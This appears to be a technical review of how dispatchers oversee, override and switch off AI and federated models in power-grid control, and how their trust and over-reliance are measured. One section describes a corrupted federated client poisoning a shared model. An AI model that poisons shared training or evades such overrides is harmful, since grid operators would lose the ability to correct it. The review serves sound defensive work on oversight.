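| 80% | 0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 92.3% |

As dispatchers' reviews catch fewer errors, the model acts alone more often because the reviews are less useful, even though the model is no safer. A TSO in this position might do better to improve the reviews, or to choose a cautious action whenever the model is unsure. Dispatchers will probably also catch a smaller share of errors if they have two minutes instead of an hour, or if they check the proposal in a simulation that uses the same faulty forecast as the model.

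High thresholds are hard to verify. To show with 95% statistical confidence that a model errs in fewer than 2% of cases, a utility needs about 150 independent cases without an error. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 99.9%, and the utility needs about 3,000 error-free cases.

A 90% interval typically leaves about 5% of outcomes above its upper end, so a flow whose interval has its upper end within the limit is safe in about 95% of cases, which does not meet a 98% threshold. The coverage also applies to all cases together and may not hold for the ones the model doesn't defer, so their error rate needs a separate check.

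### The 2021 competition with a simulated operator

RTE and its partners held a competition on deferral, "Learning to run a power network with trust", which attracted 100 participants and is described in a 2021 paper of the same name by Marot, Donnot and colleagues. The competing agents were not federated. They ran a simulated grid through 24 one-week scenarios in five-minute steps, and a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The grid had 36 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

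In Marot and colleagues' simulation, an agent could raise an alarm if it predicted that it would fail. When it did, it had to name one of three areas of the grid. The simulation represented the operator as an attention budget with a maximum of 3. Each alarm used 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 per day. The study reports no test with human operators, so the results measure the agents' warnings, not operators' trust in them.

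An agent that avoided failure earned the full 100 points. If it failed, only an alarm raised between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand counted. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem, and the score fell towards zero at both ends of the window. An alarm that named the wrong area lost a third of the points, and an agent that failed without a valid alarm lost 200 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

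The agent Xd_silly won with 57.45 points, ahead of SupremaciaChina with 47.63. Both got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. Xd_silly gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina before four. Xd_silly used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions, tested the best ones in a simulator, and raised an alarm only if none relieved the overload. Its alarms therefore came from a rule rather than a calibrated confidence estimate. SupremaciaChina combined rules with a model that estimated how appropriate an alarm was, and could send one if the estimate exceeded 70%.

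The warnings were poor at locating the problem. The published formula lowers the score in proportion to the timing error, but the listed scores fit a penalty based on the square of that error. If the penalty was squared, eight of the two agents' nine valid warnings named the wrong area, which is no better than guessing. The timing was also partly luck, because in some scenarios an agent would probably have sent another alarm if its budget had allowed it.

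The winner sent 0.63 alarms per day, or roughly 80 over the test, and five were valid warnings. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted. Under the deferral rule's costs, 80 reviews would cost 80 and each prevented failure would save 50, so the alarms would be worthwhile if an operator prevented at least two of the five failures. The competition could not show whether an operator would have prevented that many or stayed attentive through all the alarms.

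A further experiment suggests that failures become harder to warn about as agents improve. Marot and colleagues added the same alarm rule, which included an N-1 simulation, to two simple agents. The agent that took no action raised valid alarms in 21 of 24 month-long scenarios, while the one that tried to solve problems did so in only 13. The failures that remain after an agent solves the easy problems are harder to foresee than those of an overloaded grid on which nobody acts. They concluded that the competing agents were not yet trustworthy enough, and suggested that future ones should learn when to raise an alarm.

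The next competition, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), turned to carbon-neutral grids, and the winners of the 2021 competition apparently never published their methods. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* still cites the alarms, along with GridOptions, as a way to keep operators involved. An alarm like the winner's brings in the dispatcher only after the agent has failed to find a remedy, ideally with 35 minutes left, whereas GridOptions lets the dispatcher compare several options from the start.

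## How a dispatcher overrides a federated model

A dispatcher can override a model even when the model is confident and does not defer. An override is any act that replaces, blocks, constrains or switches off what the model proposes or does. The dispatcher's options depend mainly on how much time is left. With a federated model, the dispatcher's company also has to decide what to correct, because replacing one forecast leaves the shared model unchanged in every control room that uses it.

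The evidence comes from TenneT, which worked with its operators to design ways to override a non-federated tool, and from other researchers' simulations of federated controllers, which involved no operators.

### From ignoring advice to switching off

The weakest override is to ignore a tool's advice. If the tool proposes splitting a substation and the dispatcher does nothing, the grid stays as it is, but nobody can tell from the log whether the dispatcher considered the proposal or never saw it. Explicitly rejecting the proposal removes that doubt and lets the dispatcher give a reason, such as a maintenance crew at the substation.

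The dispatcher can also add a constraint, such as telling the tool to leave that substation alone, and run it again. This combines the dispatcher's knowledge with the tool's computing power, but the second calculation and check take time.

A dispatcher can veto an action that a system will otherwise take by itself. Suppose a tool announces three switching actions at once and will carry them out after two minutes. If the dispatcher needs 80 seconds to check each action in a simulator, there is time to check only one. The dispatcher has to allow or block the other two unchecked, and blocking a necessary action leaves an overload in place.

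Switching off the automation stops all its future actions, including the good ones, and someone or something else has to take over the work immediately.

These options correspond roughly to the three modes of cooperation in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. In the first, the AI advises and a person carries out every action. In the second, both can decide and act, and the person may accept, reject or modify the AI's advice. In the third, the AI controls the process, but the person can take back detailed control if something fails. GridOptions offers only the first. The paper argues that a TSO should try the others only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

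### Constraining and re-running at TenneT

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how dispatchers could steer the search in a successor to GridOptions. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, the researchers asked senior and regional operators to think aloud as they made decisions. Forecasts became more certain as real time approached, but operators had less time to use them, so the researchers designed a different collaboration pattern for each timeframe. They do not report testing the patterns with users.

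The real-time pattern begins when part of the grid fails unexpectedly and the system reports a severe breach of the safety limits. The dispatcher looks at the plans from earlier N-1 calculations, then asks for a new search that covers the loss of a second element. The dispatcher limits the search to one region and less than five minutes to speed it up. The tool returns several options with their trade-offs, and the dispatcher chooses one.

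In the intraday pattern, the dispatcher builds a plan in stages:

1. The dispatcher reviews the proposed strategies and notices that most of the effective ones set one substation in the same way.
2. The dispatcher fixes that setting and asks for the best change at a second substation.
3. If some congestion remains, the dispatcher fixes both substations and searches for a further step in case the forecast turns out to be wrong.
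4. The dispatcher adopts the plans as a set, to use one after another as conditions tighten. The system keeps recalculating with new forecasts and raises an alert if the plans no longer suffice.

The day before, weather forecasts can differ so much that they predict congestion in different places. In the third pattern, the dispatcher picks two diverging forecasts, runs a search on each, and then tests the strategies from each search against the other forecast. The results might look like this:

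| Strategy | Overload left in strong wind (MW) | Overload left in weak wind (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 15 |

A search on the strong-wind forecast ranks A first, and a search on the weak-wind forecast ranks B first. Only the cross-test shows that C never leaves more than 15 MW. The dispatcher can then refine C and, because there is still time, wait before giving any orders.

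The prototype screen puts all this on a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. In the top panel, the dispatcher chooses a forecast by its source and creation time. The middle panel shows the plans the dispatcher has pinned and the effect of each stage. In the bottom panel, the dispatcher requests and tracks new searches, including several for the same period.

The constraints apply to the search for a remedy, so they cannot correct a wrong forecast. At the smallest utility in the averaging example, every proposal would prepare for 60 MW too much load, no matter how the dispatcher constrained the search. The dispatcher would need to replace the forecast, and the prototype's source menu could allow this if the utility added its local forecast to the list.

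### Where time runs out

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes. The dispatcher takes one minute to understand the alarm and two to look at existing plans. The search takes five minutes, comparing the results takes three, and ordering the switching by telephone takes two. These steps take 13 minutes in total, which is within the limit. A second search and comparison would add eight minutes and exceed the limit by six.

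The assistant of Fuxjäger and colleagues returned its list in under three seconds. At that speed, the first round would take about eight minutes and each further round about three, so the dispatcher could fit in three rounds. The dispatcher's own comparison would take up most of that time, so speeding up the search further would help little. It would be sensible to keep the best plan so far ready to order while another search runs.

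Time is less of a problem in day-ahead planning. German planners typically take 45 minutes, which is enough for five eight-minute rounds. But some controllers have to act within fractions of a second, so nobody can review their actions individually.

### Federated controllers for grid stability

A short circuit on the high-voltage grid upsets the balance between the mechanical power driving a generator and the electrical power it delivers. The generator then speeds up or slows down according to the swing equation:

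$$M_i \, \dot{\omega}_i = -D_i \, \omega_i + P_{m,i} - P_{e,i}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the deviation of generator $i$ from normal speed, $M_i$ is its inertia, $D_i$ is its damping, $P_{m,i}$ is the mechanical power going in and $P_{e,i}$ is the electrical power coming out. If generators drift too far apart, they fall out of step and can cause cascading failures. A battery next to each generator can damp the swings by absorbing or supplying power.

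Researchers at Texas A&M University have developed a series of federated controllers for such batteries. They tested the controllers in simulations without operators, using the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid with ten generators.

In *An Interpretable Federated Learning Control Framework Design for Smart Grid Resilience*, Shahbaz, Hammad and Farraj (2025) trained neural networks to imitate a central controller that uses measurements from the whole grid. They trained the networks on one fault and tested them on four others, with the federated controller at 10% to 80% of the generators and the central controller at the rest. Up to 60%, the federated controller settled its generators faster than a simple local rule in 15 of 24 comparisons. At 70% and 80%, it was slower in all eight. It also took longer to compute. With the federated controller at half of the generators, simulating 300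 seconds took 185 seconds, compared with about two seconds for the local rule.

The second controller gives generators with more inertia a larger weight in the average. In *Inertia-Informed Federated Learning Control Framework for Distributed Smart Grid Resilience* (Shahbaz, Al-Refai and Hammad, 2026), this controller ran at nine of the ten generators and stabilised the grid after three of four unseen faults. In two of these cases it was faster than the central controller.

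The fourth fault shows how averaging can harm a local controller. The two generators closest to it had only 21.6% of the weight, while those at least five lines away had 68.2%. When trained on other faults, the controllers at the two closest generators pushed power in the wrong direction 60% to 80% of the time. After training on the fault itself, these two were no longer among the worst controllers, but the grid still did not settle. The researchers conclude that the local models can learn the right response and that averaging dilutes it. They did not test the local models alone, so it is unclear whether switching to them would have helped.

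In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) trained controllers by trial and error instead of imitation. Each controller also receives the frequency readings of the two generators most strongly coupled to its own. They simulated eight faults, three of them absent from training, with three durations each. The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, after 11.95 seconds on average. The central controller took 43.24 seconds, and the local rule failed in every trial.

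That central controller may have been an unusually weak baseline. In the inertia-weighted study, a controller of the same type settled four of the same faults in 9 to 15 seconds, compared with 39 to 66 seconds here. The two papers define settling time differently and vary the fault conditions, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the 72% reduction in settling time is probably a poor estimate of how much the method would improve on a well-tuned central controller.

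### Limits and off switches for fast controllers

One of Al-Refai and colleagues' controllers calculates a command in 0.056 milliseconds, well within the intended control cycle of 10 milliseconds. At one command per cycle, it would issue about 1,200 commands in the 12 seconds it takes to stabilise the grid, and the ten controllers together would issue about 12,000. If a dispatcher took five seconds to read and approve one command, the controller would miss 500 cycles. The 0.056 milliseconds covers only the calculation, and the researchers have not yet tested the controllers with delayed, lost or corrupted measurements.

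A person can still decide in advance how much power the controller may use. The researchers limit each command to a quarter of the generator's mechanical power, with a fixed ceiling for large generators. If a generator runs at 100 MW, its battery can supply or absorb at most 25 MW, whatever the neural network calculates. A TSO could let dispatchers lower this limit, but the study does not show whether the grid would still settle with a lower limit.

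A dispatcher could also disable the controller, but only if something else can stabilise the grid. In these simulations, the local rule failed in every trial, so switching to it would have been a mistake. The central controller would have worked, but it needs communication with all generators. The best time to decide to switch off is before a fault, while engineers can still check the replacement. None of the three papers describes a switch or limit that a dispatcher could use.

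### How federated these controllers are

The three controllers use federated averaging, but their training also depends on a central component with access to measurements from the whole grid.

| Controller | How the clients' models are combined | Central component in training | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2025) | Equal average | Controller that uses measurements from all generators | One shared model |
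| Inertia-weighted (2026) | Average weighted by inertia | Controller that uses measurements from all generators | One shared model |
| Reinforcement learning (2026) | Average weighted by recent performance | Network that receives all controllers' inputs and judges the state of the grid | A fine-tuned model for each generator |

None of them is strictly federated. This matters little if one TSO can already see all the measurements, but it removes the main reason for using federated learning when competing companies want to keep their data private. The reinforcement-learning controllers also share frequency readings during operation, so disconnecting one from its neighbours could affect its performance.

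### One action, one copy or the whole federation

An override can target a single action, the local copy of the model, or the federation that trains it. Suppose the dispatcher at the smallest utility rejects the shared model's forecast of 100 MW of extra load and enters the 40 MW that local records imply. This corrects that day's plan but not the model, which will predict 100 MW again on the next equally hot day.

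To correct the local copy, the utility can roll back to an earlier version or switch to a model trained only on its own records. Rolling back helps if a recent training round caused the error. For example, if the response to heat jumped from 25 to 40 MW per degree overnight, restoring the previous version removes the jump. Rolling back would not fix the smallest utility's original problem, because the earlier version also used 25 MW per degree, so that utility needs the model trained on its own records. Either way, the utility must also block automatic updates, or the next training round will overwrite its choice.

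The utility can also withhold its updates or leave the federation. Without the smallest utility, the shared value in the averaging example becomes

$$\frac{3{,}000 \cdot 20 + 6{,}000 \cdot 30}{9{,}000} \approx 26.7 \text{ MW per degree.}$$

The shared model now fits the smallest utility even worse than before. Withholding updates while continuing to use the model would therefore be counterproductive.

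Excluding a client that sent corrupted updates prevents new damage but does not remove the effect of its earlier updates from the shared model. Suppose the honest clients' records support a value of 20 MW per degree, but the corrupted client has pushed the shared value to 30. If each round after the exclusion closes half the remaining gap, the value falls to 25, then 22.5, then 21.25, and the control rooms use a distorted model throughout. In a neural network, some of the distortion may remain even after many rounds.

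Subtracting a corrupted client's updates from the shared model does not fully remove their influence, because the other clients trained on shared models that already contained them. The safest method is to return to a version from before the corruption and retrain without that client. This requires stored versions and the cooperation of the remaining clients. If secure aggregation hides which client sent which update, it may be impossible to identify the client to exclude.

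| Target | Possible override | Who can probably do it | What stays uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Reject it, veto it or enter another value | Dispatcher | The model, in this control room and all others |
| Local copy | Roll back, or use a local model | The utility's engineers, or the dispatcher if they have prepared a switch | The copies at other utilities |
| Federation | Withhold updates, leave, or exclude a client and retrain | The utility's management or the federation's governing body | Copies already in use, until each client replaces them |

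### Why a local rejection does not protect the neighbours

Suppose a faulty training round makes the shared model predict 80 MW too little load in every region. A dispatcher at one utility notices and corrects the forecast. The other two utilities don't see the correction, so they prepare for too little load. Because the three grids are connected, the first utility may still face unexpected flows on the lines between them.

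When a dispatcher rejects a forecast, the system should be able to warn the other clients. The warning could give the model version, the type of forecast and the size of the suspected error without revealing the underlying records. The recipients could then compare the forecast with their own data.

One utility's rejection of the model is not enough reason to switch it off. When the smallest utility replaces 25 MW per degree with 10, the model may not fit its region. In that case, the other two utilities would make their forecasts worse by copying the correction. A sudden error at several utilities after the same update is much stronger evidence of a fault in the shared model.

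### What a safe fallback needs

The fallback must not depend on whatever failed. A local load forecast is useful if a training round has damaged the shared model, but not if both models use the same faulty weather forecast. Similarly, a central controller is a poor backup for local controllers if the reason for switching is a communication failure.

The local model is a usable fallback only if someone keeps it up to date and tests it regularly, preferably by running it alongside the shared model. A utility that stopped maintaining its own forecast when it joined the federation cannot simply return to it on a hot afternoon. Dispatchers also need practice, because a procedure they have not used for two years may take them longer than the time available.

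Switching the model off can itself disturb the grid. If a controller is drawing 25 MW to charge a battery and stops abruptly, the grid suddenly has an extra 25 MW. Reducing the power gradually avoids this jump during calm operation, but during a swing the correct command may reverse within a second, and even a gradual reduction could make the swing worse. The control room therefore needs one rule for calm operation and another for swings, and a record of which actions the automation has started but not finished. It also needs conditions for switching the model back on, such as a successful test on the case that caused the problem.

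### RAND's simulation of partial adoption

Control rooms that switch off their models would share a grid with others that still use them. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), describes RAND's simulations of such partial adoption among power generators and load aggregators, which supply consumers. The study does not involve federated learning.

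In each of 1,000 steps, the simulation selects one participant, which may change how much power it produces or supplies. The participant chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{T u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is its payoff and $T$ determines how reliably it picks the best action. Participants with AI can choose from all possible actions, while the others consider only actions close to their current one. The simulation was run 50 times for each level of adoption.

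The total payoff rose slowly and stayed high when there were few AI users. It rose faster with ten or twelve AI users of each type, but more runs later fell towards a much worse equilibrium. The paper is inconsistent on whether six of each type were already too many.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the decline to rare bad choices by participants with AI, who could make large, harmful changes that the others could not offset with their small steps. The model does not represent confusion among operators without AI, which is the cause given in RAND's popular summary. Participants without AI evaluate their options correctly but have fewer of them. They also stabilise the system, because their mistakes are small.

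The researchers tested three other advantages of AI separately: faster decisions, more reliable communication and a better chance of choosing the best action. None of them caused a similar decline. When the participants with AI could also choose only nearby actions, this strict limit prevented large mistakes, and the runs settled at a stable level. But the total payoff was about −970,000, much worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with one AI user of each type.

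This is weak evidence about real grids. The paper is not peer reviewed, the model cannot represent overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. It does suggest that a TSO should test limits on the size of automated actions before relying on them. The researchers also suggest that a central authority might restore good performance by coordinating several participants at once. Dispatchers on a real grid already have some of this authority.

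### Who has the authority to override

In North America, the NERC reliability standard *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions. Generating companies and distributors must comply with these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The standard does not require them to follow a model's proposal until someone with the necessary authority issues it as an Operating Instruction.

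Dispatchers can also receive instructions from reliability coordinators, who oversee a wider area. Under a standard in Régie de l'énergie's *Normes TOP-IRO* (2017), a filing with Quebec's energy regulator, these coordinators, like dispatchers, must act or issue Operating Instructions when reliability requires it.

Several of NERC's rules would affect a decision to switch off a model that the control room uses to assess the grid:

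- The company must give its system operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of its assessment tools. If a model update took such a tool out of service, the dispatchers would have to approve the timing.
- The company must notify its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of planned outages of these tools, and of unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more.
- It must ensure an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. The fallback therefore has to be able to provide one within that time.

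In the European Union, the System Operation Guideline (Regulation 2017/1485) makes each transmission system operator (TSO) responsible for monitoring its grid, analysing possible outages, and preparing and activating remedial actions. If an action affects other TSOs, the TSOs involved must coordinate. The regulation also requires training and certification for employees who operate the grid in real time. A TSO keeps these duties when it uses a model, even one that another company trained.

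### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A controller that stabilises generators could well qualify, but it is less clear whether a load forecast that a dispatcher checks before using would. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes a full risk assessment as a first step still to be taken for GridOptions.

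Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Nobody can assess each command from a controller that issues one every 10 milliseconds, so oversight would have to rely on limits, monitoring and a safe stop.

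Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law.

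### Provider and deployer in a federation

Under the act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. In a federation, the same company can be both.

If a software company runs the aggregator and supplies the finished model under its own name, it would be the provider, and each utility using the model would be a deployer. If three utilities run the federation together without a separate company, who the provider is depends on who puts the model into service and under whose name. Each utility might count as the provider of the system in its own control room. A household whose meter only contributes updates is probably neither a provider nor a deployer.

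Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A utility that fine-tunes its copy of the model, or gives it separate normalisation layers as in FedBN, might therefore become the provider of that copy. This could depend on whether the original provider planned and assessed such changes in advance.

A utility that suspends the model under Article 26 has to tell the provider, but the suspension does not switch off the copies at other utilities. The federation's contract should therefore name someone who can withdraw a version from all control rooms and who can be reached at night.

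## How trust, reliance and operator alignment are measured

Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. To know whether its dispatchers over-rely on a model, a TSO has to measure their reliance. Researchers use "trust metric" for three different things, but only one of them, questionnaires about the dispatcher's attitude, measures trust. Records of the dispatcher's actions measure reliance, and scores computed from the model describe the model itself, whether or not anyone uses it.

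Researchers have tried the questionnaires and behavioural records with operators of non-federated tools. Computed scores exist for federated models too, but they can be obtained without observing an operator.

### Scores computed from the model

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) develops software that detects anomalies in measurements from grid sensors. The software combines the results of several detection methods according to each method's confidence. Mahapatra (2022) named the design of trust metrics as future work. Wang, Chen and Mahapatra (2025), in *Interpretability, Explainability and Trust Metrics in Anomaly Detection Method*, later examined a combined detector using only its inputs and predictions. They fitted a global surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the detector, over the whole data set and used SHAP to explain single predictions.

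Suppose the detector labels 1,000 readings as normal or anomalous, and the surrogate model used to explain it gives the same label to 950 of them. This 95% match shows that the surrogate describes the detector well, but it would be just as high if half the detector's alarms were false or if operators had stopped looking at the alarms.

A method that works without access to the model's internals would suit a control room that gets a federated model from another company. But the control room could apply the method only to its own records, so the resulting surrogate might miss how the model reacts to conditions that only other clients have seen. PNNL also has a federated version of its anomaly detection. Shinkle and Mahapatra (2024) tested it on realistic sensor data, but without operators, in *Online Detection of Power Grid Anomalies via Federated Learning*.

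Other computed "trust" scores can help a TSO decide whether a model or its data deserve trust, but they do not measure whether dispatchers trust the model or follow it. In PNNL's *Sensor Device and Data Research*, a "No Trust" flag marks a measurement that is unfit for its purpose. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which is not specific to energy, combines test results into a "Trust-KPI" for each attribute of a model. The trust scores that an aggregator gives its clients are another example.

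### Questionnaires on trust, workload and usability

For GridOptions, Viebahn and colleagues adapted a trust questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor. It covers operators' general confidence in AI decision-support tools, their familiarity with such tools, and whether they would accept the tool for daily use after first trying it. An operator who is optimistic about AI in general could score high without having learned much about this tool.

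Trust should match how reliable the tool is, so a higher trust score is not always better. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* calls this "appropriate trust" and says GridOptions still needs estimates of its own uncertainty and reliability to support it.

Trust also changes with experience and with the kind of output. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 studies with users, mostly from healthcare. In one, users said they would lose trust as soon as they saw a wrong output. In another, users trusted a diagnostic system more when it called a case malignant than when it called one benign. Dispatchers might similarly trust an overload warning more than an all-clear, and a single score would average their trust in the two.

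The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures perceived workload. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers can't tell from these ratings alone why the workload was low. A dispatcher who accepts every recommendation without reading it would probably report very little mental demand, and so would one whose tool makes recommendations easy to check.

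The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, half positive and half negative, which the operator rates from 1 to 5. The standard scoring subtracts 1 from the rating of each positive statement and subtracts the rating of each negative statement from 5. The sum, multiplied by 2.5, gives a score from 0 to 100. An operator who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 3 points per statement, for a score of 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75. The statements concern things like ease of use and how quickly people learn the tool, so a clear table based on a bad forecast can score as well as one based on a good forecast.

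Bach and colleagues cite a study of ways to make people think before they accept AI advice. Users performed worst with the designs they trusted and preferred most and found least demanding. A TSO that chose between two screens by questionnaire alone could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

### Probes, reaction times and physiological signals

Situation-awareness probes test what the dispatcher knows about the grid. The researcher typically pauses a simulation, hides the screens and asks questions such as "Which line is closest to its limit?" or "What would the second line carry if the first one failed?" The score is the share of correct answers. The pause interrupts the work, and the questions may draw attention to something the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. The score also depends on whether answers are checked against the screen or the actual grid. If the screen shows a flow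 of 90 MW and the true flow is 110 MW, a dispatcher who reads the screen correctly will still be wrong about the grid.

Reaction time is easy to log but hard to interpret. In the earlier veto example, checking one action in a simulator took 80 seconds. A dispatcher who accepts after 10 seconds cannot have done that check, but may have recognised a familiar and correct action. One who takes three minutes may be checking carefully or confused. In the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, one AI system made users 35% more efficient. Another added 77 seconds because users had to interpret and verify its output, though that extra checking could well have been worthwhile.

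Physiological signals do not depend on self-reports. Eye tracking can show whether a dispatcher looked at the load-flow table, but not whether they understood it. Heart-rate variability can indicate mental load, but a difficult phone call or the incident itself can also affect it. It can also differ from questionnaire results. In one reviewed study, users rated a physical control interface as more demanding than a digital one, but their heart-rate variability showed no increase in load.

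Researchers can learn more by combining subjective and objective measures, but only seven of the 24 studies did so. Sixteen used only subjective measures, and one used only eye movements.

For power grids, Wenskovitch's *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a way to collect data on trust, workload and usability together, and reports a pilot with one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined trust and mental load and compared performance with and without a recommender. Viebahn and colleagues also scored how closely operators' steps matched the expected pattern. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the AI4REALNET project has defined 62 indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring trust, workload and user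 experience. No operator in these grid studies is known to have used a federated model.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

To measure reliance, someone has to record whether the dispatcher accepted each recommendation and establish whether it was right. Two rates follow:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right recommendations rejected}}{\text{all right recommendations}}$$

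Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. Dispatcher A accepts all of them. Dispatcher B accepts 85 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Dispatcher C also accepts 87, but is much worse at choosing which to accept.

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Agreement with the tool | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90 |
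| Dispatcher B | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 87% | 20% | 5.6% | 93 |
| Dispatcher C | 78 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 87% | 90% | 13.3% | 79 |

B agrees with the tool less often than A but makes more right decisions. B and C agree with it equally often, but C makes 14 fewer right decisions. With this tool, a dispatcher who agrees 87% of the time could make anywhere from 77 to 97 right decisions, depending on which 13 recommendations they reject.

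An acceptance rate alone does not show whether operators accepted the right recommendations. Eurelectric reports that operators accept 70–85% of recommendations from Enline's assistant, a figure that comes from Enline itself. At 85%, operators could have accepted every correct recommendation and no wrong ones. But if half the recommendations were wrong, they must have accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones.

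The last column of the table counts every rejection of a wrong recommendation as a right decision, and every rejection of a right one as a wrong decision. But a dispatcher who rejects a bad switching plan may choose another bad one, and a dispatcher who rejects a good plan may find one just as good. If only half of B's eight correct rejections led to right decisions, B would have 85 + 4 = 89 right decisions, one fewer than A. Unless some of the five mistaken rejections also led to right decisions, B would need at least six of the eight to do so to have more than A.

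Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight. Rejecting a good switching plan may only mean paying for redispatch, while accepting a bad one may leave the grid insecure. If the first mistake had a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 50, A's ten mistakes would total 500 and B's seven would total 2 × 50 + 5 × 5 = 125. B's advantage would then be much larger than a difference of three decisions in 100 suggests.

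The deferral rule depends on these two rates. The share of errors a dispatcher catches is 1 minus the over-reliance rate, and the share of correct outputs the dispatcher wrongly replaces is the under-reliance rate. With the earlier costs (1 for a review and 50 for any error), B's reviews are worthwhile when the model's confidence is below about 91%.

It is often hard to tell which recommendations were right, because most lines do not fail on a given day and an insecure plan usually has no visible consequence. An engineer can check a recommendation afterwards by repeating the N-1 calculation with the measured loads. A recommendation that fails this check may still have been sensible given the forecast, so it helps to record both whether it was reasonable at the time and whether it proved correct.

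A dispatcher may also accept a recommendation without being influenced by it. If B had already chosen the same action in 70 of the 87 accepted cases, the tool changed at most 17 decisions. To find this out, researchers have to ask for the dispatcher's choice before showing the recommendation, which takes time and changes how the dispatcher works.

A single pair of rates can hide large differences between situations. In a driving study that Bach and colleagues describe, users relied on the AI significantly more when there was no risk than when the risk was high. A TSO should therefore calculate the rates separately for routine and critical situations, and a federation should calculate them for each utility.

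### How many errors it takes to measure over-reliance

Over-reliance is harder to measure with a better model because operators see fewer wrong recommendations. Viebahn and colleagues' test of GridOptions included no situation in which the tool gave a less than ideal solution, so the test cannot provide an over-reliance rate.

Suppose a dispatcher rejects all of 10 independent wrong recommendations. The observed over-reliance rate is zero, but the dispatcher may just have been lucky. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of rejecting all $n$ wrong recommendations is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

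$$(1-q)^{n} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10 recommendations this gives 26%. The dispatcher may still accept up to about one wrong recommendation in four.

| Wrong recommendations, all rejected | Over-reliance may still be as high as | Recommendations needed if 10% are wrong | Recommendations needed if 0.6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100 | about 1,700 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 | 5,000 |
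| 59 | 5% | 590 | about 9,800 |
| 299 | 1% | 2,990 | about 50,000 |

The 0.6% in the last column is the error rate of the federated version of PNNL's anomaly software, which was 99.4% accurate on synthetic anomalies, compared with 99.6% for the central version. This accuracy is for individual measurement samples, so the share of false alarms may be quite different. If 0.6% of a tool's recommendations were wrong and a dispatcher received 20 a day, collecting 59 wrong ones would take about 16 months.

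The limit also affects the comparison between A and B. B accepted two of 10 wrong recommendations, so B's true over-reliance rate may be as high as 51%. A dispatcher with that rate would reject about five of the 10 and, if B's other results stayed the same, would make about 90 right decisions. The evidence that B does better than someone who accepts everything is therefore weak.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one faulty weather forecast causes 10 wrong recommendations in an afternoon, a dispatcher who notices the fault will reject all of them. Those rejections are closer to one test than to 10, and the limit for a single test is 95%.

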